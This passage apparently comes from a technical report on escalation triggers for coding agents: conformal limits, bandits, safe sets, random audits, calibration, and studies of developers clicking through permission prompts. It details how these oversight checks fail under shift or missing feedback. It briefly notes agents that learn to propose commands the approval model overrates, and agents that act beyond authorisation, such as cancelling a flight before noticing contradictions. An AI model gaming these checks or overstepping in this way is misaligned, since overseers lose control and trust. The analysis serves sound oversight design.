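The developer, the approval model and the cut-off are unchanged. Selective risk has more than tripled because there are fewer safe commands to dilute the mistakes. Selective risk exceeds a 5% limit once 44% of the commands are destructive. A 5% limit on errors among all commands holds until 80% are destructive, but by then the developer would object to 14% of what the agent runs.

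A lower bound on approval of each command doesn't depend on the mix of routine and destructive commands. If the agent keeps separate records for the two kinds, the bound for destructive commands stays below τ = 0.9, so the agent runs only routine ones without asking. Its selective risk stays at 1%, but the share of commands it asks about rises from 10% to 50%, so the developer spends more time answering instead of losing more data.

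An agent using safe sets also escalates commands of a completely new kind, if the features show that they are new. But suppose the agent has run a clean-up script hundreds of times, and a colleague edits the script so that it also deletes customers' uploads. The command's text and the folder are unchanged, so the bound stays high and the agent doesn't escalate. A designer could add a fingerprint of the script's contents to the features. The edited script would then count as new, but so would a script with any harmless edit.

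A conservative bandit with a cumulative budget can use approvals of old commands to offset failures on new ones. With μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, 400 approved runs allow 93 failures in a row by Du and colleagues' accounting. All 93 could be on a kind of command that the agent first tried that day. In the stage-wise version, past approvals can't offset later failures.

### Reweighting old verdicts

When only the mix of commands has changed, the designer can still use old verdicts by reweighting them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each past case by its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of such cases now divided by their frequency before. In the example, destructive commands have become five times as common and routine ones five ninths as common, so a past destructive command counts nine times as much as a past routine one.

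With 99 past commands, 90 routine and nine destructive, the ordinary conformal cut-off at a 5% limit is the 95th smallest of their scores. If the new command is destructive, the routine commands have a total weight of 90, the past destructive ones 81 and the new one 9. The new command therefore has 5% of the total weight of 180, so the cut-off has to be the largest of the 99 scores. The agent may run the command only if a refusal would be more surprising than any verdict the developer gave on those 99, so it will escalate nearly every time.

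Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After they shifted the mix of test cases, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more because they depend largely on a few heavily weighted cases. Under their formula, the 1,000 past commands in our example have an effective sample size of about 360.

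Cruder guarantees divide the size of the calibration set by the largest ratio, which would leave an effective size of only 200. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which this ratio is 21 in one small region and about 0.99 everywhere else, yet these guarantees are as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller. The paper develops tighter bounds for such cases.

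Weighting also requires knowing the ratios or estimating them accurately. A coding agent can easily count two kinds of command, since it logs everything it runs and counting doesn't require verdicts. Estimating ratios for arbitrary shell commands is much harder. If a kind of command never occurred in the old data, its ratio is infinite and no weighting can help.

Without ratios, a designer can use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that a shift can raise an error rate by at most this distance. In the example the distance is 0.4, so the share of all commands that are both unwanted and run could rise from 1.5% to at most 41.5%. It actually rises to only 3.5%, so the bound is far too loose to set a threshold with.

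*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for arbitrary new cases, even ones an attacker picks after studying the model.

1. Fit a rule that predicts the developer's verdicts on labelled past commands.
2. Collect a batch of new commands without verdicts.
3. Look for another rule of the same type that agrees with the first on the old commands but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
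4. Escalate the commands on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

With high probability, the agent then makes few errors on the new commands and would escalate few of the old ones. The share of new commands it escalates exceeds the share of old commands it would escalate by at most the total variation distance between the two command distributions.

The batch is essential because an attacker who finds one harmful command that the agent approves can repeat it a thousand times, and the copies look suspicious only when seen together. Inspecting a batch suits an agent that queues its work overnight, but not one that decides on each command as it comes. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the correct verdict on any given command stays the same. If even the best rule of the chosen type were wrong 1% of the time, errors and needless escalations could not in general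 be kept below the order of 10%, ignoring constants.

### Shift in tests of language models

Experiments in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the score matters at least as much as the guarantee. Two Qwen3 models chose among listed options and abstained when unsure. The researchers calibrated the triggers mostly on familiar tasks, then tested them on nine shifted tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types. Each model had three training runs, for a total of 27 tests per model. The table counts the tests in which more than 10% of the answers given were wrong.

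| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set holds one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Tested cut-off on the model's top probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Tested cut-off on a learned error score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The conformal sets do not guarantee a limit on selective risk, so some of their failures are unsurprising. The other two rows use the same binomial test on the same calibration data and differ only in the score. The learned score also takes into account the number of options and the gap between the top two. It did not lower the larger model's action rate, since the model answered about 56% of the shifted questions under both cut-offs.

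Unfamiliarity predicted errors poorly in these tests. A score based only on distance from the calibration data ranked wrong answers above right ones 54% of the time on the small model and 50% on the large one, where 50% is chance. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked familiar. This implies that an agent using safe sets, which escalate whatever is far from the record, would ask many unnecessary questions and miss some errors. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full method still answered about 60% of the time.

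Simple counting worked much better for detecting a change in the mix. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model predicted each answer in a window of 50 cases with the usual frequencies, and detected 95% to 99% of such changes. The coding agent could count destructive commands in the same way, without needing any verdicts. It would expect about five in 50 and see about 25 after the shift.

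Separate limits also carry over to new conditions better than a single limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* calibrated its controllers on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested them on the fourth. Errors on target fields stayed within 2% in all 24 combinations of model and tool set with conformal limits for each role, but in only 12 with a single conformal limit.

A fixed cut-off failed under a bigger change, in which the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in what the agent read. A simpler controller then let through 4.8% of target fields with harmful changes on average, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the role-based controller on labelled examples of the new attack restored the guarantee and brought the average down to 0.04%, but it did not make the score more informative, and the controller then blocked or altered 84% of the harmless fields.

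A trigger can become unreliable even when the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) changed the numerical precision and randomness setting of eight small language models while keeping the tasks fixed. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the models would be when the settings differed. A team that moves its approval model to a cheaper server setting should therefore recalibrate the trigger, even if the developer and project are the same.

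### An overseer whose standards change

A change in the developer's standards doesn't show in the commands, so the agent can't detect it by counting them. Suppose the developer has approved a command 400 times in a row, which gives an exact lower bound of 0.993, but would now refuse it every time because a release is close. It takes 33 refusals to bring the bound below 0.9. An agent that used the mean with a uniform prior would need 44, so pessimism speeds up the correction slightly.

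Bottero and colleagues never remove an action from their safe set, so the command would stay in it even after 400 refusals. A safe set recomputed from the current bounds would drop the command after 33 refusals.

A window speeds this up. If the agent uses only the last 50 verdicts, two refusals are enough to make it go back to asking, because 48 approvals out of 50 give a bound of 0.88. But the agent also overreacts to chance. A developer who steadily approves 97% of requests will refuse at least two out of 50 about 44% of the time, and each time the agent would start asking again. A short window also caps the bound. Fifty approvals with no refusals give 0.94, so the agent could never meet a threshold of 0.99, which requires 299 consecutive approvals.

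Discounting replaces the sharp edge of the window with weights that shrink with age. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of past case i, fixed in advance, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The designer doesn't need to know what kind of change has occurred, but the bound is small only if the cases that differ most get little weight. If nothing has changed, every distance is zero and the weighting does no harm to coverage. Likelihood-ratio weights have no such protection if the designer applies them to data that haven't shifted.

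Suppose each verdict counts 1% less than the next newer one, and the developer's standards changed 100 verdicts ago. Verdicts from before the change then hold 36% of the weight, so coverage can fall by at most 36 percentage points. That limit drops to one point after about 460 new verdicts. With equal weights and 1,000 old verdicts, the limit after 100 new verdicts would be 91 points. These are worst cases, and the loss would be much smaller if the developer changed their mind about only a few commands. The drawback of this weighting is that the agent's effective sample can never exceed about 200 verdicts, however long it works. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that actual coverage can vary widely when the effective sample is small.

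On a data set of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it. That test supplied the true value after every prediction, which a coding agent can't count on.

A Gaussian process can include time as another feature, so that an old answer becomes weaker evidence even if no new one arrives. Suppose the prior mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the agent has learned that a command's probability of approval is 0.98. If the correlation between that answer and the present falls by 1% a week, the bound two standard deviations below the mean is 0.905 after one week and 0.871 after two. At τ = 0.9, the agent would ask again in the second week. Permission that expires suits a project whose rules change often. Somebody still has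 to choose how fast the correlation falls, and verdicts from a calm period are weak evidence of how suddenly the next change will come.

### Errors that produce no correction

All these counts assume that the agent receives the developer's refusals. If the bound is 0.993, the agent runs the command without asking, so it never receives the 33 refusals. Limiting the record to the last 50 verdicts doesn't help, because an agent that has asked nothing for a year still has the same 50 approvals on record. Verdicts have to expire by age for forgetting to have any effect. With a 30-day window, an empty record would force the agent to ask again, but it would then need 29 new approvals for each class of commands every month, or 580 questions a month for 20 classes.

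The trigger shapes its own data in other ways. Retraining the approval model only on verdicts about escalated commands would skew it, just as recalibrating a conformal cut-off on those verdicts skews the cut-off. The mix of commands may also drift toward those the agent can run without asking, because they are the fastest way to finish a task. An agent under training pressure may learn to propose commands whose chance of approval the model overestimates.

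*Adaptive conformal inference* shows how much depends on this feedback. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error limit α with a working level αₜ that changes after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the conformal set missed the true verdict and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, set to 0.005. With a 5% limit, a miss lowers the working level by 0.00475, which makes the next set larger and the agent more likely to ask a question. A correct set raises the level by 0.00025, so 19 correct sets offset one miss.

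The long-run error rate approaches 5% however the commands or the developer change, even if someone chooses them to cause trouble, and the proof makes no assumptions about those changes. If the working level falls below zero, the set contains every verdict and can't miss, so the level rises again. If the level starts at 5%, the average error rate after T cases is within 191/T of 5%. This bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 cases and falls to one point after about 19,000.

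In forecasts of share-price swings, the adaptive method stayed close to its 90% coverage target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But the guarantee covers only the average over the stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, so the errors may all fall in the week before a release.

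Unlike a forecaster, who learns the true price every day, the coding agent doesn't learn the developer's verdict on a command it has already run. If it counts silence as success, each unnoticed mistake raises the working level when it should lower it. After 200 silent runs, the level has risen from 5% to 10%, and the agent is more willing to act without asking, even though it has no evidence that the developer approved of those runs.

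*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) handles the opposite kind of missing feedback. Its language model gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when it answers, and no verdict when it says "I don't know". One rating gives information about many cut-offs, because every cut-off at or below the answer's score would also have allowed the answer. The method uses this to limit selective risk, with an excess that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, the same rate as with full feedback. It could suit a coding agent whose mistakes are obvious, such as unwanted reformatting that the developer promptly undoes. It doesn't suit an agent that leaks a password unnoticed, because the leak wouldn't get a thumbs-down.

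### Random audits

The remedy is the random spot checks suggested for SafeOpt. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build a trigger around such checks. It limits the share of the agent's errors that escape review, with guarantees that need no assumptions about the data or the scores. For a coding agent, the simplest version works like this:

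1. If a command scores below the current cut-off, ask the developer.
2. If it scores at or above the cut-off, ask anyway with a fixed probability γ, here 5%, and otherwise run it.
3. If the developer refuses a command from step 1, lower the cut-off slightly.
4. If the developer refuses a command from a spot check, raise the cut-off a lot.

The steps are unequal because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 that the agent would have made, most of them unseen. Weighting an observation by 1 divided by the probability of making it is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If at most 10% of errors may escape, it takes 170 errors caught below the cut-off to lower it as much as one error found in a spot check raises it.

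With a step size of 0.05, the share of errors that escape is within 40/n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors the agent proposes. If the developer would refuse 2% of commands, getting within one percentage point takes 4,000 errors, or 200,000 commands. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unwanted actions as a share of all commands. It gets within one point of its target after 4,000 commands, but it has the same weakness as the conformal limits, since an agent that rarely acts could be wrong nearly every time it does.

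They tested the approach on replies that language models gave to unsafe requests. GPT-5.4 judged each reply eight times, the share of "safe" votes served as the score, and existing human ratings served as the verdicts. On 7,040 replies from SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe replies that escaped review was close to the target. On StrongREJECT, which includes attempts to disguise the request from automated judges, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) presents an earlier method of this type that also limits how often the system wrongly rejects a good answer. That limit matters if the agent may drop commands without asking, because the developer never sees those mistakes either.

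Missing verdicts slow learning, and Gibbs and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. In the worst case, the gap to the best possible trigger after T decisions shrinks as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) if every verdict were visible. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would leave a gap of 1% instead of 0.1%.

Audits also let a designer estimate the error rate of any trigger. Suppose an agent runs 9,000 routine and 1,000 destructive commands in a month. The developer reviews a random 2% of the routine commands and 20% of the destructive ones, and objects to one of the 180 routine commands and 30 of the 200 destructive ones. The raw objection rate is 31 out of 380, or 8.2%. Each routine objection stands for 50 commands and each destructive one for five, so the corrected estimate is (50 + 150)/10,000, or 2%. Large weights can make this estimate noisy. Here, one more routine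 objection would raise it by half a percentage point.

*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content-review system in production, uses this correction for items that the system passed without review. It also caps extreme weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines audits with a model that predicts the missing verdicts. The estimate stays unbiased even if that model is wrong, as long as the evaluator chooses the audits at random with known probabilities, rather than only by following the developer's suspicions.

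A modest audit rate can be slow to expose a change. At 5%, the agent would propose an average of 660 newly unwanted commands before collecting the 33 refusals needed to outweigh 400 approvals. Using only the latest 50 verdicts reduces that average to 40. Auditing more after an unexpected result could also help. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reserves part of a small labelling budget for regular checks and spends the rest in short bursts after such results. It discounts old labels and corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

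The spot checks must also continue indefinitely, unless the overseer's standards stay fixed, as Plaut and colleagues assume their mentor's policy does. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) keeps a constant minimum probability of review for every answer that its automated auditor didn't flag, so no kind of error can escape review entirely.

Audits use the same attention as escalations. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires with each question, and finds that escalating everything is less safe than escalating somewhat less. At a 5% audit rate, collecting the 59 clean verdicts that support a 5% limit takes about 1,180 commands, and the 299 for a 1% limit take about 6,000. The developer could review harmless commands in a batch at the end of the day, which is less disruptive. Deletions have to be audited before they run, because a later refusal improves the next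 decision but doesn't bring back the data.

The four triggers respond to the three changes as follows.

| Trigger | New kinds of command | Changed standards | No verdict after acting | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandits | A cumulative budget spends old credit on them; a stage-wise floor escalates them | Old credit can cover dozens of refusals | Credit grows if silence counts as success | A floor for each command, with audited rewards |
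| Safe sets | Escalate, if the features reveal the novelty | A set that never shrinks keeps the command forever | Bounds stay where they were | Current bounds, a model that includes time, and audits |
| Selective prediction | Selective risk can exceed its limit when the mix changes | The old cut-off stays until someone retests it | Retests see only low-scoring commands | Separate limits, retested on random audits |
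| Conformal abstention | Likelihood ratios can correct a changed mix, but not a wholly new kind | Decaying weights or adaptive updates help if verdicts arrive | Adaptive updates become bolder | Adaptive updates with weighted spot checks |

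## What miscalibrated confidence does to each trigger

A trigger can fail even if nothing changes after deployment, because its numbers were wrong from the start. For example, the approval model might give a 0.9 probability of approval to a group of commands when the developer approves only 80% of them. The harm from this error depends on how the trigger uses the probability.

### A threshold on the model's own probability

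Suppose the agent compares the model's probability directly with τ, and every probability is too high by μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the agent then acts whenever the true probability is at least τ − μ. With τ = 0.9 and μ = 0.08, it runs commands whose chance of approval is as low as 82%. If the probabilities are instead too low by 0.08, the agent asks about every command with less than a 98% chance of approval.

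At the lowered threshold, the expected loss from acting is

(1 − τ + μ) × E = Q + μE,

so acting is worse than asking by μE. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a question, that is 0.8 of a question. If it is a hundred times as bad, it is eight questions. The same bias therefore does the most damage where the stakes are highest.

A pessimistic margin offsets some of this bias. If the agent subtracts a margin m from the model's probability, it acts when the true probability is at least τ + m − μ. A new agent with a margin of 0.15 is safe despite the bias. But the margin shrinks as the record grows, and the bias doesn't shrink with it. With a margin of 0.01, the agent acts when the true probability is as low as 0.83. The exact binomial bound avoids this problem because it uses the developer's decisions rather than the model's probabilities.

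Designers can also correct the probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequency. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that Platt scaling cut the average gap between confidence and success on GPT's software patches from 0.42 to 0.01. But GPT's original estimates ranked a successful patch above a failed one only 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. After the correction, nearly every patch would probably get an estimate close to the overall success rate of 35%, and an agent that escalates below 0.9 would escalate them all.

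### Cut-offs that depend only on the ranking

Suppose the model reports the square root of the true probability, so it reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.81. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would let through commands with an 81% chance of approval. A designer who tested cut-offs against the developer's past decisions would instead settle on about 0.95, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.9. The agent would then run the same commands as it would with a model that reported the true probability.

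Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any distortion that preserves the ranking leaves the available combinations of action rate and selective risk unchanged. Recalibration therefore can't improve a tuned cut-off. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, observed this with agents in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the loss from poor decisions about when to intervene stayed the same.

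Another cause of that loss was that many of the tasks with a high predicted chance of failure were beyond rescue. When that chance was above 70%, the best choice was to hand over to an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%. Training the same kind of predictor on the value of handing over, instead of on the risk of failure, cut the loss by more than four fifths. The choice of what to predict matters more when a stuck agent is deciding whether to ask for help than when it needs permission, because the developer's answer always settles whether a command may run.

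Shaikh proves that calibration controls the excess cost of an escalation rule and concludes that calibration matters more than a smarter router. Shaikh's rule compares a probability with a threshold computed from costs, so a biased probability leads to wrong decisions. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' point, which concerns thresholds that the designer can choose freely. They note that it doesn't extend to a fixed threshold.

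Tuning a cut-off works only if a model's confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Shen asked eleven small language models to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, however accurate the model was. Gemma3-1B answered only 25.5% of the science questions correctly. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030, but no cut-off could make its answers reliable. With 200 labelled questions per set and an exact binomial test, Shen could certify a 20% error limit for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and a 10% limit for none.

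The designer also has to test the cut-off on the task where it will be used. Shen applied cut-offs chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Conformal limits with a useless score

If commands are exchangeable, a conformal limit holds even when the score ranks them badly, because the rank-based argument works for any score. The designer only has to fix the scoring rule before using the calibration verdicts.

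Suppose the developer refused ten of 99 past commands. If unwanted actions can make up at most 5% of all commands, the agent can run four of those ten. With a perfect confidence score, it could run 93 of the 99. With a score from a random-number generator, it could run about 45% of commands, and the developer would object to about one in ten of those, the same rate as if the agent ran everything. The limit would still hold, but the agent would ask unnecessarily about roughly half of all commands.

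### Intervals of the wrong width

Conservative bandits and safe sets compute intervals directly from the developer's answers, so they need correct constants for noise and smoothness rather than a calibrated model.

The noise constant is easier to get right than the smoothness constant. For yes-or-no answers, the value of ½ in the second section's linear bound is always large enough if the answers are independent. If the developer clears prompts ten at a time without reading them separately, the answers are not independent, and the intervals should be roughly three times as wide. A bandit that counts each class of commands separately doesn't need a smoothness constant.

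A Gaussian process needs a value for B, the limit on how complicated the true function can be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a wrong value in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function for which the correct B was 10. The permitted failure probability was 1% in the two runs of the experiment that used the formula.

| Interval width | Runs with an unsafe action |
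|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with B = 10 | 0 |

Two standard deviations is a common rule of thumb, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used it for their drone. How well it works depends heavily on the function. In a separate test on 100 functions, the interval missed the true function somewhere in 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

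Setting B very high can make the intervals so wide that the safe set stops growing. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that nobody can yet derive B from what engineers typically know. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data and proves safety guarantees for the resulting algorithm.

Fiedler and colleagues instead remove B from the safety check. Their algorithm admits an action at distance d from a past measurement y if

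y − N − c × d ≥ τ,

where N is the largest possible measurement error and c is the limit on how fast the function can change. This suits a sensor with small errors, but not approvals. A "yes" counts as 1, yet it could come from a developer who approves such commands only 5% of the time. N would have to be close to 1, and no command would ever pass.

### How language models decide to escalate

Some agents have no separate trigger, so the language model itself decides whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how eight models from four families make this choice. The cases came from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether reviewers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a person preferred. They also used moral dilemmas as an extra check.

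Each model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's *implicit threshold*.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the hint is certain to be right. By the cost formula from the first section, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. A team that swapped one model for the other would unintentionally change its tolerance for risk.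 Neither model size nor architecture predicted the threshold.

The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but the gap between the two ranged from −38 percentage points on loans to +27 on toxic comments. Overconfidence didn't always make a model more willing to act. Mixtral 8x7B's estimate of its own accuracy was 97%, but it was among the models most reluctant to act.

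DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the thresholds. They set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for a question, which makes the best threshold 75%, and measured how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
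| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the penalties barely helped Qwen unless it was also allowed to reason. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for errors rose, even when their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice.

Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios and only 48% to 68% at a ratio of four. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own accuracy.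 A coding agent trained this way would still need a reliable accuracy estimate from elsewhere, and a lower bound computed from the developer's record could provide one.

A model's stated confidence is also more useful for some tasks than for others. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, low confidence helped identify which answers to structured questions a person should review, but it was a poor guide to whether a software fix was right. The exact figures may not carry over to other models. The difference between tasks is more credible because *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* also found that confidence ranked patches at close to chance.

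*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when not to act, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change to the other, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair fully right.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not. They were hardly more cautious when the task would change something. They declined or asked in 63% of those cases, compared with 62% of cases that only required a report. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of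 the failures came after the agent had seen it. The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not their successors, which may do better. Still, the results support using a trigger outside the model that is built to treat irreversible commands differently.

### Calibrated on average, wrong about deletions

A model can be perfectly calibrated but still useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of a model that always outputs the average success rate. If the developer approves 95% of all commands, a model that outputs 0.95 every time is calibrated, but an agent using it with a threshold of 0.9 would run every command.

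Suppose a better model gives a score of 0.95 to 950 routine commands and 50 deletions. The developer would approve 925 of the routine commands and 25 of the deletions, which is 95% of the total. Assume an unwanted routine command is as bad as ten questions and an unwanted deletion is as bad as a hundred. If the agent ran all 1,000 commands, the unwanted routine commands would be as bad as 250 questions and the unwanted deletions as bad as 2,500. The deletions would cause 91% of the harm, but a calibration check wouldn't reveal a problem. Platt scaling can't help, because it gives commands with the same score the same adjusted score.

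Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, found such offsetting errors in many but not all combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks. Their method learns which inputs have similar errors and averages the gap between confidence and outcome among them, so the designer doesn't have to name the groups in advance. In regions with large errors, correcting the confidence locally worked better than methods that use the score alone. But the method needs enough similar labelled inputs to average over, and these are hardest to get for rare commands.

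If the designer can name the groups, the aim is *multicalibration*, which means calibration within every group at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of groups, the data needed grow as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, the data needed grow as about 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

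The measure of error also weights each group by its share of cases. If deletions are 1% of commands, a model that is off by 50 percentage points on deletions has a measured error of only 0.5 points. Keeping the error on deletions within five points would require an ε of 0.0005. Separate limits for each role, as in conformal risk control, avoid this dilution.

Overlapping groups need even more data. Ten yes-or-no labels, such as "deletes files" or "uses the network", can divide commands into as many as 1,024 cells. Clearing a threshold of 0.9 in every cell would take at least 29 approvals per cell, or almost 30,000 in total. Even for a single group, estimating an approval rate near 90% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 verdicts. If deletions are 1% of commands, collecting that many verdicts on deletions would take about 14,000 commands, and the developer would have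 to judge every deletion.

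## When the overseer's approvals are poor evidence

A bound can describe a developer's approvals accurately and still be a poor guide to what the agent should do. Christiano's approval-directed agents predict an overseer's considered judgment, but a permission prompt usually records a much quicker one, such as a "yes" the developer clicked in the middle of another task.

### Clicking through

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a developer may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

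A controlled study is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

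The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, to match the classifier, a developer would have to be more than six times as likely as these testers to stop a dangerous command.

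Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

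### A correct bound on careless approvals

The testers approved the dangerous command in 910 of 1,053 trials, which gives an exact 95% lower bound of about 0.85. With τ = 0.8, the agent would therefore run such a command without asking. The bound is correct, since people like these testers do approve such commands more than 80% of the time. A hundred times as much data with the same approval rate would raise the bound only to 0.86.

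A higher threshold helps less than it seems to. At τ = 0.9 the agent would escalate, but the testers would still approve the command 86% of the time. Late in a session they approved about 95% of dangerous commands. A thousand decisions at that rate would give a bound of 0.94, so the agent would stop escalating even at τ = 0.9.

An approval is evidence that a command is harmless only if the developer approves harmless commands more often than dangerous ones. Suppose the developer approves 97% of harmless commands and 86% of dangerous ones, and 1% of all commands are dangerous. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.9%, while a refusal raises it to about 4.5%.

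Standing permissions are even weaker evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If an agent counted every command that ran under such a rule as an approval, one decision could count as hundreds of approvals, and the user may have made it just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about coding agents and files, links 80 of the reports to automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

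*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether overseers disagree with an agent less over time, because a decline may mean they are becoming more acquiescent, not that the agent is improving. The lower bound on approval rises in either case, so a rise doesn't show that the agent has improved.

### A classifier that looks for consent

Auto mode's classifier judges whether the user has authorised the action, rather than predicting whether the user would click "yes". It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about the actions the first stage flags.

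Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results from March 2026. An action is "overeager" if the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

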